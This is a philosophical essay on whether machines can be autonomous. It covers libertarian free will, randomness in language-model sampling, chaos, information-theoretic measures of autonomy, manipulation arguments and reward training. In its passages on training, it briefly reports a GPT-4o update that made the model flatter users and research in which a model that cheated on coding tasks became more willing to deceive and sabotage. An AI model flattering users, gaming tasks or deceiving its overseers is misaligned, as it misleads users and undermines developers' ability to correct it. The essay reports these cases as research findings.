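In the free will debate, libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people do act freely. They therefore hold that some human choices are undetermined. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane developed a well-known libertarian account that does not rely on a soul.

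Kane argues that a person is ultimately responsible for an act with a sufficient cause only if she is at least partly responsible for that cause. For example, if her generous character makes a gift inevitable, she must have helped to form that character through earlier acts. Those acts may have had sufficient causes too, but the series cannot go back forever, because her life had a beginning. Kane concludes that some acts in her life, which he calls self-forming actions, must have had no sufficient cause.

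Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and call for help, but also to get to the meeting. He suggests that such a conflict makes the activity in her brain chaotic, so that it magnifies tiny undetermined events in individual nerve cells. A separate network of cells works towards each choice, and each network acts as noise that hinders the other. Whichever she chooses, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

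### Noise and quantum events in the brain

Kane's account requires undetermined events in the brain that are large enough to affect a choice. Nerve cells are certainly noisy. The channels in their membranes open and shut at irregular moments. An impulse that reaches a synapse, the junction between two cells, often releases no chemical messenger, and at many synapses in the brain this happens more than half the time.

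However, some of what looks like noise is a response to other cells. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into nerve cells in slices of rat cortex. The timing of the impulses drifted between trials when the current was steady, but the cells repeated their impulses to within about a millisecond when it fluctuated, more like the current a cell receives in a living brain.

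Even real noise can be deterministic. Much of it comes from the thermal motion of molecules, which classical physics describes by deterministic laws. Libertarians have therefore often turned to quantum physics. According to *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013), the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced in 1928 that physics no longer conflicted with free will, and the physicist Arthur Compton described how a "massive switch amplifier" might magnify quantum fluctuations until they affected the brain, though both later backtracked.

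The physicist Roger Penrose went further and argued that quantum states extending across parts of the brain play an essential role in consciousness. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that contact with the surroundings would destroy such states within 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas the relevant activity in nerve cells takes at least a thousandth of a second. Supporters of Penrose's theory dispute the calculation. Even if Tegmark is right, his result does not refute Kane, whose theory requires undetermined events but not long-lasting quantum states.

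Schroeder dismisses quantum indeterminacy too quickly, on the grounds that human actions happen on a much larger scale. A Geiger counter turns the decay of one atom into an audible click, so quantum events can have large-scale effects. The eye is nearly as sensitive. In 1942 Selig Hecht and two colleagues found that people could see a flash when their retinas absorbed only about 5 to 14 photons, and absorption is a quantum event. But this shows only that chance can affect what people see. Nobody has proved or ruled out that an undetermined event has ever changed a deliberate choice. If physicists discovered that everything in the brain is deterministic, the amended definition would imply that no one had ever been autonomous.

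### The luck objection

The usual objection to the idea that human choices are sometimes undetermined is that such choices would be a matter of luck. Peter van Inwagen gave a version of this objection in 2000, although he believes in free will. In his example, Alice is undecided between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe a thousand times to the state it was in shortly before her choice. If the choice is undetermined, she lies in some of the replays, perhaps in about half. Her character, reasons and efforts up to that point are the same every time, so none of them explains why she lies in one replay and not in another.

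Kane replies that chance doesn't always excuse people. Suppose undetermined events in an assassin's nerves make his hand unsteady, so that he might miss. If he hits his target, he is responsible, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. Kane thinks the same is true of the businesswoman whichever way she chooses, because she was trying to do both things.

This reply shows at most that a choice can be someone's own despite chance, whereas the amendment requires chance to help make it their own. The assassin is a poor example of chance helping in this way, because he would be at least as responsible if his hand were steady. Kane describes the indeterminacy as an obstacle to what the agent is trying to do. He values it because it means the past contains no sufficient cause of the choice, which matters only to someone who accepts his principle of ultimate responsibility. A compatibilist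 could keep the two competing efforts and say that deterministic laws determine which one succeeds.

Lloyd makes a similar point about people who toss a coin when they can't make up their minds and let the result settle the matter. He concludes that if determinism takes away our agency, randomness does too.

Some libertarians, including Roderick Chisholm in the 1960s, hold that the person herself causes her choice, rather than any event inside her. They therefore reject the premise that rule-following parts wholly produce what humans do, so they don't need the amendment.

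### How a language model uses random numbers

A language model calculates a score z for every word it might produce next, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

(Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often parts of words.) T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the online shop's agent is about to approve or refuse a refund, and at T = 1 the words "approve" and "refuse" have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to about 0.84 and 0.16.

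To choose a word, the software draws a number u between 0 and 1. It picks "approve" if u is below 0.7 and "refuse" otherwise. The number usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed formula whose output looks random. A toy version is

x_new = (5x + 3) mod 16, u = x_new/16,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. The starting value of x is the seed. A seed of 2 gives 13, then 4, then 7, so u is 0.8125, 0.25 and 0.4375. Three customers with identical messages would get a refusal, an approval and another approval. If someone restarts the program with the same seed and the same messages, the decisions will be the same. Practical generators use much larger numbers, but they repeat in the same way.

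In practice, the same message often gets different answers, usually because the service picks a new seed each time. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most probable word and needs no random number. This happens because computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they made the calculations independent of how many requests the server was handling, all 1,000 answers were identical.

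None of this makes the agent undetermined, but an engineer could easily change that. She could replace the formula with a physical source of random numbers, such as a detector that registers whether a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror or bounces off it. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nothing would then determine whether a customer got the refund, so the agent would meet the amendment. Its instructions, its parameters and the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would stay the same, and no customer would notice the difference. It is hard to believe that such a change could make a system govern itself if it did not already.

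Kane could answer that chance has to enter between two efforts that the agent is really making. Perhaps the shop's agent makes no efforts. But then that is why it lacks autonomy, and it would lack autonomy with either source of numbers.

### Chaos

The other amendment concerns unpredictability. Even a short program can be chaotic, like the double pendulum. Take a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

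x_new = 4x(1 − x).

The program reaches about 0.55 after twelve steps if it starts from 0.3, but about 0.15 if it starts from 0.3001. An observer who knows the starting value to only three decimal places can't predict the program's value after twelve steps, although each step is simple arithmetic. Nobody would call this program autonomous. Covrigaru and Lindsay, who also reject this criterion, think chaos makes determinism more plausible, presumably because it shows how a system that obeys strict laws can appear not to.

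A computer stores its numbers exactly, so anyone with a copy of the program, its input and its seed can run the copy and learn the result in advance. Nobody can record the state of a brain that precisely. But if autonomy meant that nobody could copy a system and run it ahead of time, a double pendulum would be autonomous, because nobody can copy its exact state either. A person's autonomy would also depend on other people's instruments. She would lose it if scientists perfected a brain scanner, even if her own thoughts and abilities stayed the same.

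### Whether a decider can foresee its own decision

Lloyd describes a limit on prediction that better instruments would not remove. He treats a decider as a computer program that either answers a yes-or-no question or runs forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. So no general method can determine, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision or what that decision will be.

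Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders that have a limited number of steps, T, and counts silence as "no". A general predictor for these deciders exists, because it can run any decider for T steps and see what happens. Lloyd argues that it must sometimes take longer than the decider does. Number all the deciders and all the questions, and let f(d, k) be the predictor's answer for decider d and question k. If f always finished in time, someone could build a contrary decider g that finishes in time too and follows the rule

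g(k) = the opposite of f(k, k).

This decider has its own number, which we can also call g. If it receives question g, it must answer f(g, g), because the predictor is always right. But its rule also requires it to give the opposite answer. This is impossible, so no general predictor can always finish in time.

Lloyd infers that a decider cannot in general know its own decision without going through the process of deciding, and he thinks this explains why people feel free. The theorem applies only to methods that must work for every decider, so many individual decisions can still be easy to predict. Lloyd recalls studying the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant at length before ordering his usual half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. The theorem is also about the number of computational steps, not the time they take, so a fast enough computer could simulate a brain and announce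 its decision first. Lloyd accepts this but says the decision would still be open from the decider's own point of view.

The result also applies to machines. An ordinary thermostat has only two internal states and cannot simulate itself, so Lloyd does not think it would regard itself as free. He thinks a computer's operating system meets the criteria if it can get more memory when needed, because it can simulate other programs and has to allocate time and memory to itself.

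Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that a decider asks itself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I at least partially model my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? A decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. The test does not address whether this belief is true. Lloyd admits that someone could build a simple automaton that always answers "yes, yes, yes, no".

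Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Free agency and determinism*, propose a property they call computational sourcehood, which they consider closer to actual free agency. Roughly, a process has this property if nobody can predict the process without reproducing its relevant features, however long the prediction takes. It would then make sense to call the process the source of its own actions. But a computer program, like a brain, might have this property.

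### Deriving agency from irreducibility

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) argues that unpredictability is part of autonomy. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no significantly faster way to learn its outcome than to run it. The orbit of a single planet around a star is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between.

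Azadi counts an agent as autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, generates actions from its own internal logic, and can both read from and write to its environment. The argument has three steps:

1. An autonomous agent that can achieve arbitrary goals can carry out any computation.
2. If a system can carry out any computation, some questions about its future are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them in every case.
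3. A system with an undecidable future is computationally irreducible, at least from some starting states.

The first step is doubtful. Azadi shows how to build an agent that meets the definition and can carry out any computation, but not that every agent meeting the definition can. The later theorems also drop the condition about arbitrary goals. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers which rooms are clean, chooses the next one and cleans it seems to meet the definition. If the robot and its flat have a finite number of possible states, an observer with enough time could work out everything they will do.

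Azadi's formal treatment of irreducibility has another problem. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Azadi claims that the complexity of an irreducible process's history grows in proportion to time, even if the process is deterministic and its initial state is given. But a program containing the rules and the number of steps can reproduce the whole history, and a step count of one million takes only about 20 bits to specify. The program might take a very long time to run, but Kolmogorov complexity measures its length, not its running time.

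Even if the theorems were correct, they would show only that autonomy implies unpredictability, not the reverse. Azadi's example of an irreducible process is Rule 110, which governs a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell is on if it or its right-hand neighbour was on, unless it and both its neighbours were on. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation, but a row of cells following it has no goals to choose among and no standards to endorse.

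Azadi nevertheless denies that AI systems, however complex, can have genuine agency. Azadi cites the biologist Johannes Jaeger, who argues that algorithms cannot generate true agency. The theorems do not imply that AI systems lack agency, since an ordinary computer with enough memory can carry out any computation. If Jaeger is right, something other than unpredictability separates humans from machines.

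Lloyd gave the verdict on the thermostat in the table. The other entries come from applying each criterion to the test cases.

| | Is its behaviour undetermined? | Does Lloyd's limit on self-prediction apply? | Does it meet Azadi's initial definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not to any useful extent | No: it cannot simulate itself | No, if it only reacts to the temperature |
| Chess program | Only with a physical random source | No: it models positions, not itself | Arguably, when it plays on a real or simulated board |
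| Language-model agent | Only with a physical random source | Yes, if it can write and run programs with enough memory | Yes, though Azadi denies that it has genuine agency |
| Adult human | Unknown | Yes, if physical laws that a computer could simulate govern the brain | Yes |

### Measuring autonomy in bits

A fair coin is unpredictable, but its last toss has no influence on the next. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, tentatively proposed a measure of autonomy on which the coin would score zero: how much information a system's present state gives about its next state when the recent history of the environment is already known.

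The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the shop agent's choice between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has about 0.88. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. In a form adapted from Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, the measure is

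A_m = H(S_t | E_(t−1), …, E_(t−m)) − H(S_t | S_(t−1), E_(t−1), …, E_(t−m)).

The vertical bar means "given", and m is the number of past steps of the environment that the observer knows. The first term is the uncertainty about the system's state when the observer knows only those past steps. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this non-heteronomy, because it is above zero only if the environment's history does not determine what the system does. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's previous state. Subtracting it excludes uncertainty due to pure chance.

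Four systems, each with a single bit as its state, show how this works. At every step, each system receives an input of 0 or 1 from a fair coin. The observer does not know the system's initial state. The exclusive-or rule gives 1 if the input and the present state differ and 0 if they are the same. The table uses m = 1, so the observer knows the latest input.

| How the system gets its next state | Uncertainty, knowing the input | Uncertainty, knowing the input and the present state | Score |
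|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Combines input and present state by exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Flips a fresh coin of its own | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Blinks, always switching to the opposite state | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |

The deterministic blinker gets the highest score possible for a one-bit system, and the random coin-flipper scores zero, so on this measure chance is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. But the measure scores the blinker too high, because a blinking light has no more control over itself than a thermostat does, and arguably less.

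The exclusive-or system is harder to interpret. An observer learns nothing about its next state from its present state or its input alone, but the two together determine it. Bertschinger and colleagues warn that their measure works well only if the system cannot influence its environment and does not combine with it in this way. If the system fully controls its environment, they suggest ignoring the environment and measuring only how much information the present state gives about the next. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) compares the two measures and gives exclusive-or as the standard example of a system and its environment acting jointly. The simpler measure gives the exclusive-or system 0 and the blinker 1.

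Both scores of 1 also depend on what the observer doesn't know. If she learns the blinker's initial state and counts the steps, she always knows its next state, so she learns nothing new from its present state and its score falls to zero. The exclusive-or system, like any deterministic system, also scores zero for an observer who knows its initial state and every input since then. For such an observer, a system can score above zero only if past chance events still affect its state. A lamp that randomly settled on or off, with equal probability, when someone first plugged it in and has stayed that way ever since would still score 1.

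### Comparing measures on simulated automata

Albantakis compared this measure with many others on small simulated automata, which had to follow a path and turn left or right at signs. Their networks had at most four hidden units between the sensors and the motors, and evolved by variation and selection. Each sign had a fixed meaning in one version of the task, but in the other two the meanings changed from trial to trial, so an automaton could do well by working out what a sign meant and remembering it. Albantakis ran 50 simulations of each version and analysed the 97 automata that completed every path.

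With four steps of sensor history, the score was close to zero when the signs had fixed meanings and about 1 bit when they did not. It varied little among automata that had evolved for the same version of the task. The extra bit was probably the memory of what a sign meant. Since that information came from outside the automaton, Albantakis notes that the score might fall to zero with a longer history, and the measure would then detect only random noise. She argues that memory should still count toward autonomy, because it makes a system less dependent on its immediate surroundings.

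Bertschinger and colleagues also defined a causal version of their measure, for cases where researchers know how the system works. Albantakis set each automaton to every possible state and calculated what would happen next, rather than only watching it perform its task. The resulting scores differed considerably among automata that did the same task equally well. She concludes that two systems with identical behaviour can differ widely in autonomy, because autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

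Becker (2022), in *Mind and Machine*, illustrates this view by comparing a can-can dancer with a patient whose knee a doctor taps with a hammer. Their legs may move in the same way, but only the dancer acts autonomously. According to Becker, Albantakis thinks that only networks with feedback, where signals loop back through the units, should count as autonomous. The experiment does not establish this. Networks with and without such loops differ sharply in integrated information, a measure of how far a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, but networks without loops score zero by definition.

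All of these measures require someone to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, which Bertschinger and colleagues recognised as a problem. Becker mentions slime moulds, whose cells can live separately or fuse into a single mass. A language-model agent raises the same difficulty. If its conversation text belongs to the environment and the seed is fixed, the text so far determines the model's next word, and the agent scores zero. If the text belongs to the agent, the score can be very high, mainly because each new state contains all the text of the one before.

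## Whether being designed by others makes the difference

Another way to amend the mechanistic definition is to say that a mechanism lacks autonomy if other agents installed its goals. This objection to machine autonomy is stronger than determinism, because it could separate humans from machines even if both are deterministic mechanisms. Engineers decided what a chess program would try to achieve, but nobody decided this for its human opponent.

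The amendment also fits Dworkin's judgment about the addict whom a clinic hypnotises into approving of her treatment. Philosophers have developed more extreme examples, mostly to argue about determinism and moral responsibility.

### Pereboom's four cases and Mele's zygote

Derk Pereboom, who denies that anyone deserves blame, describes four versions of the same murder. In each, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Plum's reasoning responds to reasons, and he approves of the desire he acts on, so he meets conditions that many compatibilists set for responsibility. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe the cases roughly as follows:

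1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. He would not have done so without their intervention.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would later reason in this way and kill White.
3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society that gives him the same tendencies.
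4. Plum lives in an ordinary deterministic world and develops the same tendencies without any manipulation.

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum is not responsible if scientists settle his decision by pressing a button. He then argues that no case differs from the next in a way that affects responsibility. For example, scientists who programmed Plum decades ago settled his decision as surely as scientists who press a button today. If so, Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors outside his control determined his decision in every case.

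Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one comparison. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain painting to disappear in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into someone who steals it. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who steals the painting thirty years later. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. The argument runs:

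1. Ernie is neither free nor responsible when he steals the painting.
2. Ernie does not differ from ordinary people in a deterministic world, such as Bernie, in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility.
3. Therefore ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible.

Anyone who argues that being designed rules out autonomy in machines but not in humans must accept line 1 and reject line 2. If Diana's plan takes away Ernie's freedom but he and Bernie do not differ in any way that matters, Bernie is not free either, and the amendment has excluded humans again. Stephen Kearns raises a related objection to all arguments of this kind. He argues that if manipulation itself undermines responsibility, manipulated people differ from ordinary ones, and we can conclude nothing about ordinary people from the argument. If it does not, the manipulators are irrelevant. A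 defender of the amendment can accept the first option but must then explain what is special about manipulation.

These examples are about responsibility, which may not be the same as autonomy. John Martin Fischer has suggested that people who find something wrong in such cases are noticing that the victim lacks autonomy, and that someone can be responsible without being autonomous. If he is right, the examples support the amendment better than they support Pereboom.

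### Robots with engineered values

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä apply examples like these to machines. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers will eventually build robots with consciousness, emotions and an ability to reflect critically on their values. They argue that such robots might still not be autonomous, because autonomy also depends on how the robots acquired these capacities.

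They rely on another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

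On Mele's account, the brainwashers compelled Beth's new values. Roughly, a person has a compelled value if she cannot shed it and did not arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots, including those that learn, have compelled values too. A robot needs an objective before it can learn anything, such as a reward function (a formula that scores its behaviour), or it would have no motivation to act. They regard the reward function as a value that engineers installed and the robot cannot shed. They contrast the robot with an imagined soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist.

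Hakli and Mäkelä expect the reply that genes and upbringing program humans too. They answer that outside influences do not always undermine autonomy, but that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. They repeated the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

Patrick Hew had proposed a similar condition in 2014. He argued that an artificial agent can deserve moral praise only if outside humans do not entirely supply its rules for behaviour and the mechanisms that produce those rules. He thought no foreseeable technology would meet this condition, so humans would keep full responsibility for what their machines do. Like Samuel, who traced a machine's apparent intentions to its programmer, he would not give a machine credit for forming new rules if people had given it the method.

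A person passes Hew's test because evolution, rather than another human, supplied her ability to learn. But suppose scientists built a human embryo from raw chemicals by copying an ordinary one, without trying to control how the child would behave. Humans would then have supplied the child's entire learning mechanism, yet she seems to deserve as much praise for her kindness as the child who grew from the original embryo.

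Hakli and Mäkelä face the opposite problem. They point out that, on Mele's account, compulsion need not come from an agent. But a baby feels hunger and fears pain before she has any control over her mental life, and she will probably never lose these drives completely. If values compelled from the start undermine autonomy whatever their source, they undermine human autonomy too. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a person's other values are not compelled, but then they need to show that the same cannot be true of a robot.

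### Responsiveness to reasons and ownership

Fischer and Ravizza also consider a person's history when assessing responsibility, but they do not require her to have chosen her starting point. They require her to be responsive to reasons and to own the mechanism she acts from, and together they call these conditions guidance control. To be moderately responsive, she must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and she must act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Someone who would give up smoking for a bonus of £500 but saw no reason to do so for £600 would fail, because her pattern makes no sense.

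A person makes the mechanism behind her decisions her own by taking responsibility for it, which means she sees her choices as having effects in the world, accepts that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them, and bases both beliefs on evidence. Children normally learn to do this by being held to account, as when a parent tells a girl off for hitting her brother but not for tripping over him. Beth has never taken responsibility for the way of thinking that the brainwashers gave her, so her first decisions after the brainwashing do not come from a mechanism of her own.

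Battaglia (2026) argues in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* that machines cannot properly meet either condition, because both depend on relations between people who demand and give reasons. On her account, a machine cannot own the mechanism it acts from because it cannot recognise others as moral equals or answer blame with justification or remorse.

Battaglia claims that no machine could qualify, "no matter how advanced". A language model that writes "I take full responsibility" does not refute her. If training made it write this after every complaint, including unfounded ones, the statement would not rest on evidence. But another system might not have this defect in how it forms its view of itself. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions alone do not imply Battaglia's claim, because they do not specify who, if anyone, built the mechanism.

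### Hard-line and soft-line replies

A "hard-line" reply to these arguments accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. Harry Frankfurt, whose account of endorsement doesn't depend on where a desire came from, took a hard line on nearly all such cases. If Beth wholeheartedly approves of her new life, he would regard it as hers.

McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, defends a hard-line reply to Pereboom by going through the four cases in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded person who starts with Plum in the ordinary deterministic world has no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible, so she should leave the question open. If no case differs from the next in a way that matters, she should also leave it open when the scientists press the button. McKenna adds that new parents and religious converts sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling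 the change, and people still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards.

A hard-liner has no reason to exclude a machine just because someone designed it. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) goes further and argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. That possibility does not imply that any existing system is responsible. The hard line is easier to accept for Ernie, who has had a whole life to think and change his mind, than for Plum in the seconds after the button is pressed.

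Soft-line replies accept that manipulated people lack responsibility but deny that ordinary people are in the same position. Many soft-liners say the brainwashers wronged Beth by bypassing her capacity to assess her own values. This explanation does not require a manipulator. In one variation, an electromagnetic storm gives a kind woman, Natalie, a killer's values overnight, and she seems no more responsible than if scientists had changed her. But bypassing cannot explain what is wrong in Ernie's case, because a zygote has no capacities to bypass. Fischer accepts this and regards Ernie as responsible.

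On this view, the timing of an AI system's training matters. When developers first train a network, it has no values and no ability to assess any, so they bypass nothing, and the network's history is like Ernie's. If they later retrain the system once it can assess its values, its history is more like Beth's. A soft-liner could therefore hold that the original training is compatible with autonomy but some later changes are not.

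### Code, training and upbringing

The parity reply is that nobody chooses their genes, parents or native language, so being shaped by outside influences cannot distinguish machines from people. This is true, but it does not answer Hakli and Mäkelä, who think that the kind of influence matters. To answer them, we need to compare the histories of machines and people in more detail.

The simplest case is hand-written code, such as the share-buying program that Johnson and Verdicchio describe. Its programmers may find its purchases surprising, but they fixed its criteria in advance, so it will never start to select companies for treating their workers well. The program fits Johnson and Noorman's view, which Tollon criticises, that designers' intentions determine what an artificial system can do.

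When a system is trained by reward, its designers decide less of what it does. In an experiment that Johnson and Verdicchio mention, Google engineers gave robotic arms rough instructions for opening a door, added a small random change to the movements on each attempt, and kept the movements that worked best. No one specified the final movements in advance, although the engineers chose the goal.

Developers also use rewards to shape a language model's character. Anthropic described its method in the constitution for its model Claude, which it published in January 2026. After training the network to predict text, Anthropic trains it on further documents, including stories about Claude, and on examples of an AI behaving well in conversations and tasks. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour it wants. In the constitution, Anthropic gives reasons for most of its guidance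 and mostly tries to develop good judgement instead of imposing strict rules.

A simplified calculation shows what a reward does. Suppose a shop's agent approves an £80 refund that breaks the shop's rules with probability p = 0.7 and refuses it with probability 0.3. A grader gives a reward R of 0 for approving and 1 for refusing. The expected reward is

J = pR_approve + (1 − p)R_refuse = 0.3.

Training changes the score z of each answer in the direction that increases J:

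Δz_approve = ηp(1 − p)(R_approve − R_refuse) and Δz_refuse = −Δz_approve.

With a step size η of 1, the score for approving falls by 0.21 and the score for refusing rises by 0.21, which lowers the probability of approving from 0.70 to about 0.61. In practice, training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters.

The grader is not involved after training. The shop's agent does not calculate R when it answers a customer, and it need not want a high reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet fruit, but a person who eats a peach is not trying to have more descendants. This is a problem for Hakli and Mäkelä's claim that the reward function is the robot's own value. They could reply that the installed values are the tendencies training leaves behind. That would improve their argument, but developers have much less control over these tendencies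 than over a formula they write themselves.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update unintentionally made GPT-4o so eager to please that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another reward that kept flattery in check. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to deceive and sabotage in other situations. These other behaviors largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, much as a child can learn to bluff at cards without becoming a liar.

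Parents also praise and scold, and get results they didn't intend. Twin studies attribute roughly 40 to 50% of the variation in adult personality to genetic differences, and little to growing up in the same home. Parents can influence a child's values only indirectly. The child can also ask why she should share her toys, decide the answer is bad, and find different company when she is older.

| | Hand-written code | Training by reward | Human upbringing |
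|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the first goals? | Programmers | Developers, through their choice of rewards and data | Nobody sets the basic drives; parents and others influence the rest |
| How precisely? | Exactly, apart from mistakes | Roughly, with unintended results | Very roughly |
| Can the learner resist? | No | Barely: its tendencies affect which answers it tries, but it cannot normally refuse an update | Yes, increasingly with age |
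| Can it change its values later? | Only as the code allows | Within a conversation; lasting changes usually need further training | Yes, within limits |
| Who can rewrite it directly? | Anyone who controls the code | Anyone who controls the parameters | Almost nobody, apart from the crude effects of drugs and surgery |

Training by reward falls between upbringing and hand-written code in most rows. It is imprecise, like upbringing, and the learner can do little about it, as with hand-written code. It would also fall somewhere in the middle of Boden's scale of how far a system's controlling mechanisms are self-generated.

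The soldier's son therefore illustrates the difference better than Hakli and Mäkelä's point about reward functions. He changed because killing made him uncomfortable and he thought about why. He did not choose to be capable of that discomfort, but he used it to revise values his father had given him. A language-model agent may criticise its instructions during a conversation, but this usually does not change its parameters.

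### Intent, precision and continuing control

The differences between these histories matter only if they affect autonomy. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) assesses several theories of what is wrong with being under another agent's influence. These theories focus on the manipulator's intention, precision or continuing control.

Robyn Repko Waller proposes that a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the person arranged for the other to have that intention. Diana intended Ernie's theft, but nobody intended Bernie's. De Marco and Cyr object that Waller's condition also covers someone who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it, though Waller says the reduction in blame may be very small.

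They also describe Sally, a kind woman to whom scientists give a killer's values so that she will murder her neighbour George. The scientists make a mistake, and she murders another neighbour, Henry, instead. Nobody intended this, but she seems no more responsible than if the plan had worked. Appealing to the designers' intentions raises the same problem for AI. OpenAI intended GPT-4o to be polite and did not intend it to flatter people, but it would be strange to conclude that the flattery was the model's own and the politeness was not.

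Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that the source of an action is the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable causal relation to it. Suppose Ernie decides to steal, but a text message then tells him that his sister has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets about the theft. His decision would not have led to the theft in those circumstances. Diana would have foreseen the message and made a different zygote so that the theft still happened. They therefore regard her decision, not his, as the source of the theft.

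This theory gives more support to the autonomy of language models than to Ernie's. When a moving story persuades the shop's agent to approve a refund, the agent's own processing of the message largely determines the result, and its developers' decisions from a year earlier are a poor guide to it. But this theory also has a counterexample. A novice surgeon tries to turn a kind woman, Nelida, into a killer, and succeeds only by luck. Most of his later patients die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Because the surgeon has little control, the theory implies that Nelida's own decision is the source of the murder she commits. Yet she seems just as much a victim as she would if he had been an expert. A designer's lack of precision may make it harder to blame the designer for a particular outcome, but it does not make the values any more the victim's own.

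Gideon Yaffe's theory is about continuing control. He imagines two men who grow up confined to a dark room, one because a captor wants to make him docile and the other through bad luck. If the first man began to think for himself, his captor would step in to stop him. Nobody would stop the second man, so more lives are open to him. De Marco and Cyr reply that a manipulator could die just after changing someone's values, and the victim would seem no freer. They also cite Frankfurt's example of a neuroscientist who stands ready to change a man's decision but never needs to. Many people judge the man responsible because he decided for himself.

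These examples show that continuing control is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove responsibility for a particular action, but it may still affect whether someone governs her own life. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if her master never interferes, because she lives as she does only with his permission. An AI system's developer usually has far more power than such a master, since the developer can monitor the system, retrain it or shut it down. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine this kind of oversight, for safety reasons, since training might have produced bad values that nobody has noticed. However, having good reasons to control a system does not make the system independent.

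Parents normally lose this power as a child grows up, while developers can keep it for as long as they control the parameters. Most AI systems differ from most adults in this respect, but the difference does not come from design itself. If a government could rewrite a naturally conceived woman's values at will, she would be in the same position as the AI system. If a developer published a model's parameters and someone ran a copy that nobody else could alter, the copy would escape the developer's control without becoming any better at choosing its goals.

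## Whether being alive makes the difference

A language model that nobody could alter would still differ from its users, because it would not have to do anything to keep existing. Its parameters could sit on a disk for ten years and then work as before, whereas a person who stops breathing dies within minutes. Some biologists and philosophers think this difference explains why humans are autonomous and machines are not. They would amend the mechanistic definition to say that a mechanism lacks autonomy unless it produces and maintains itself.

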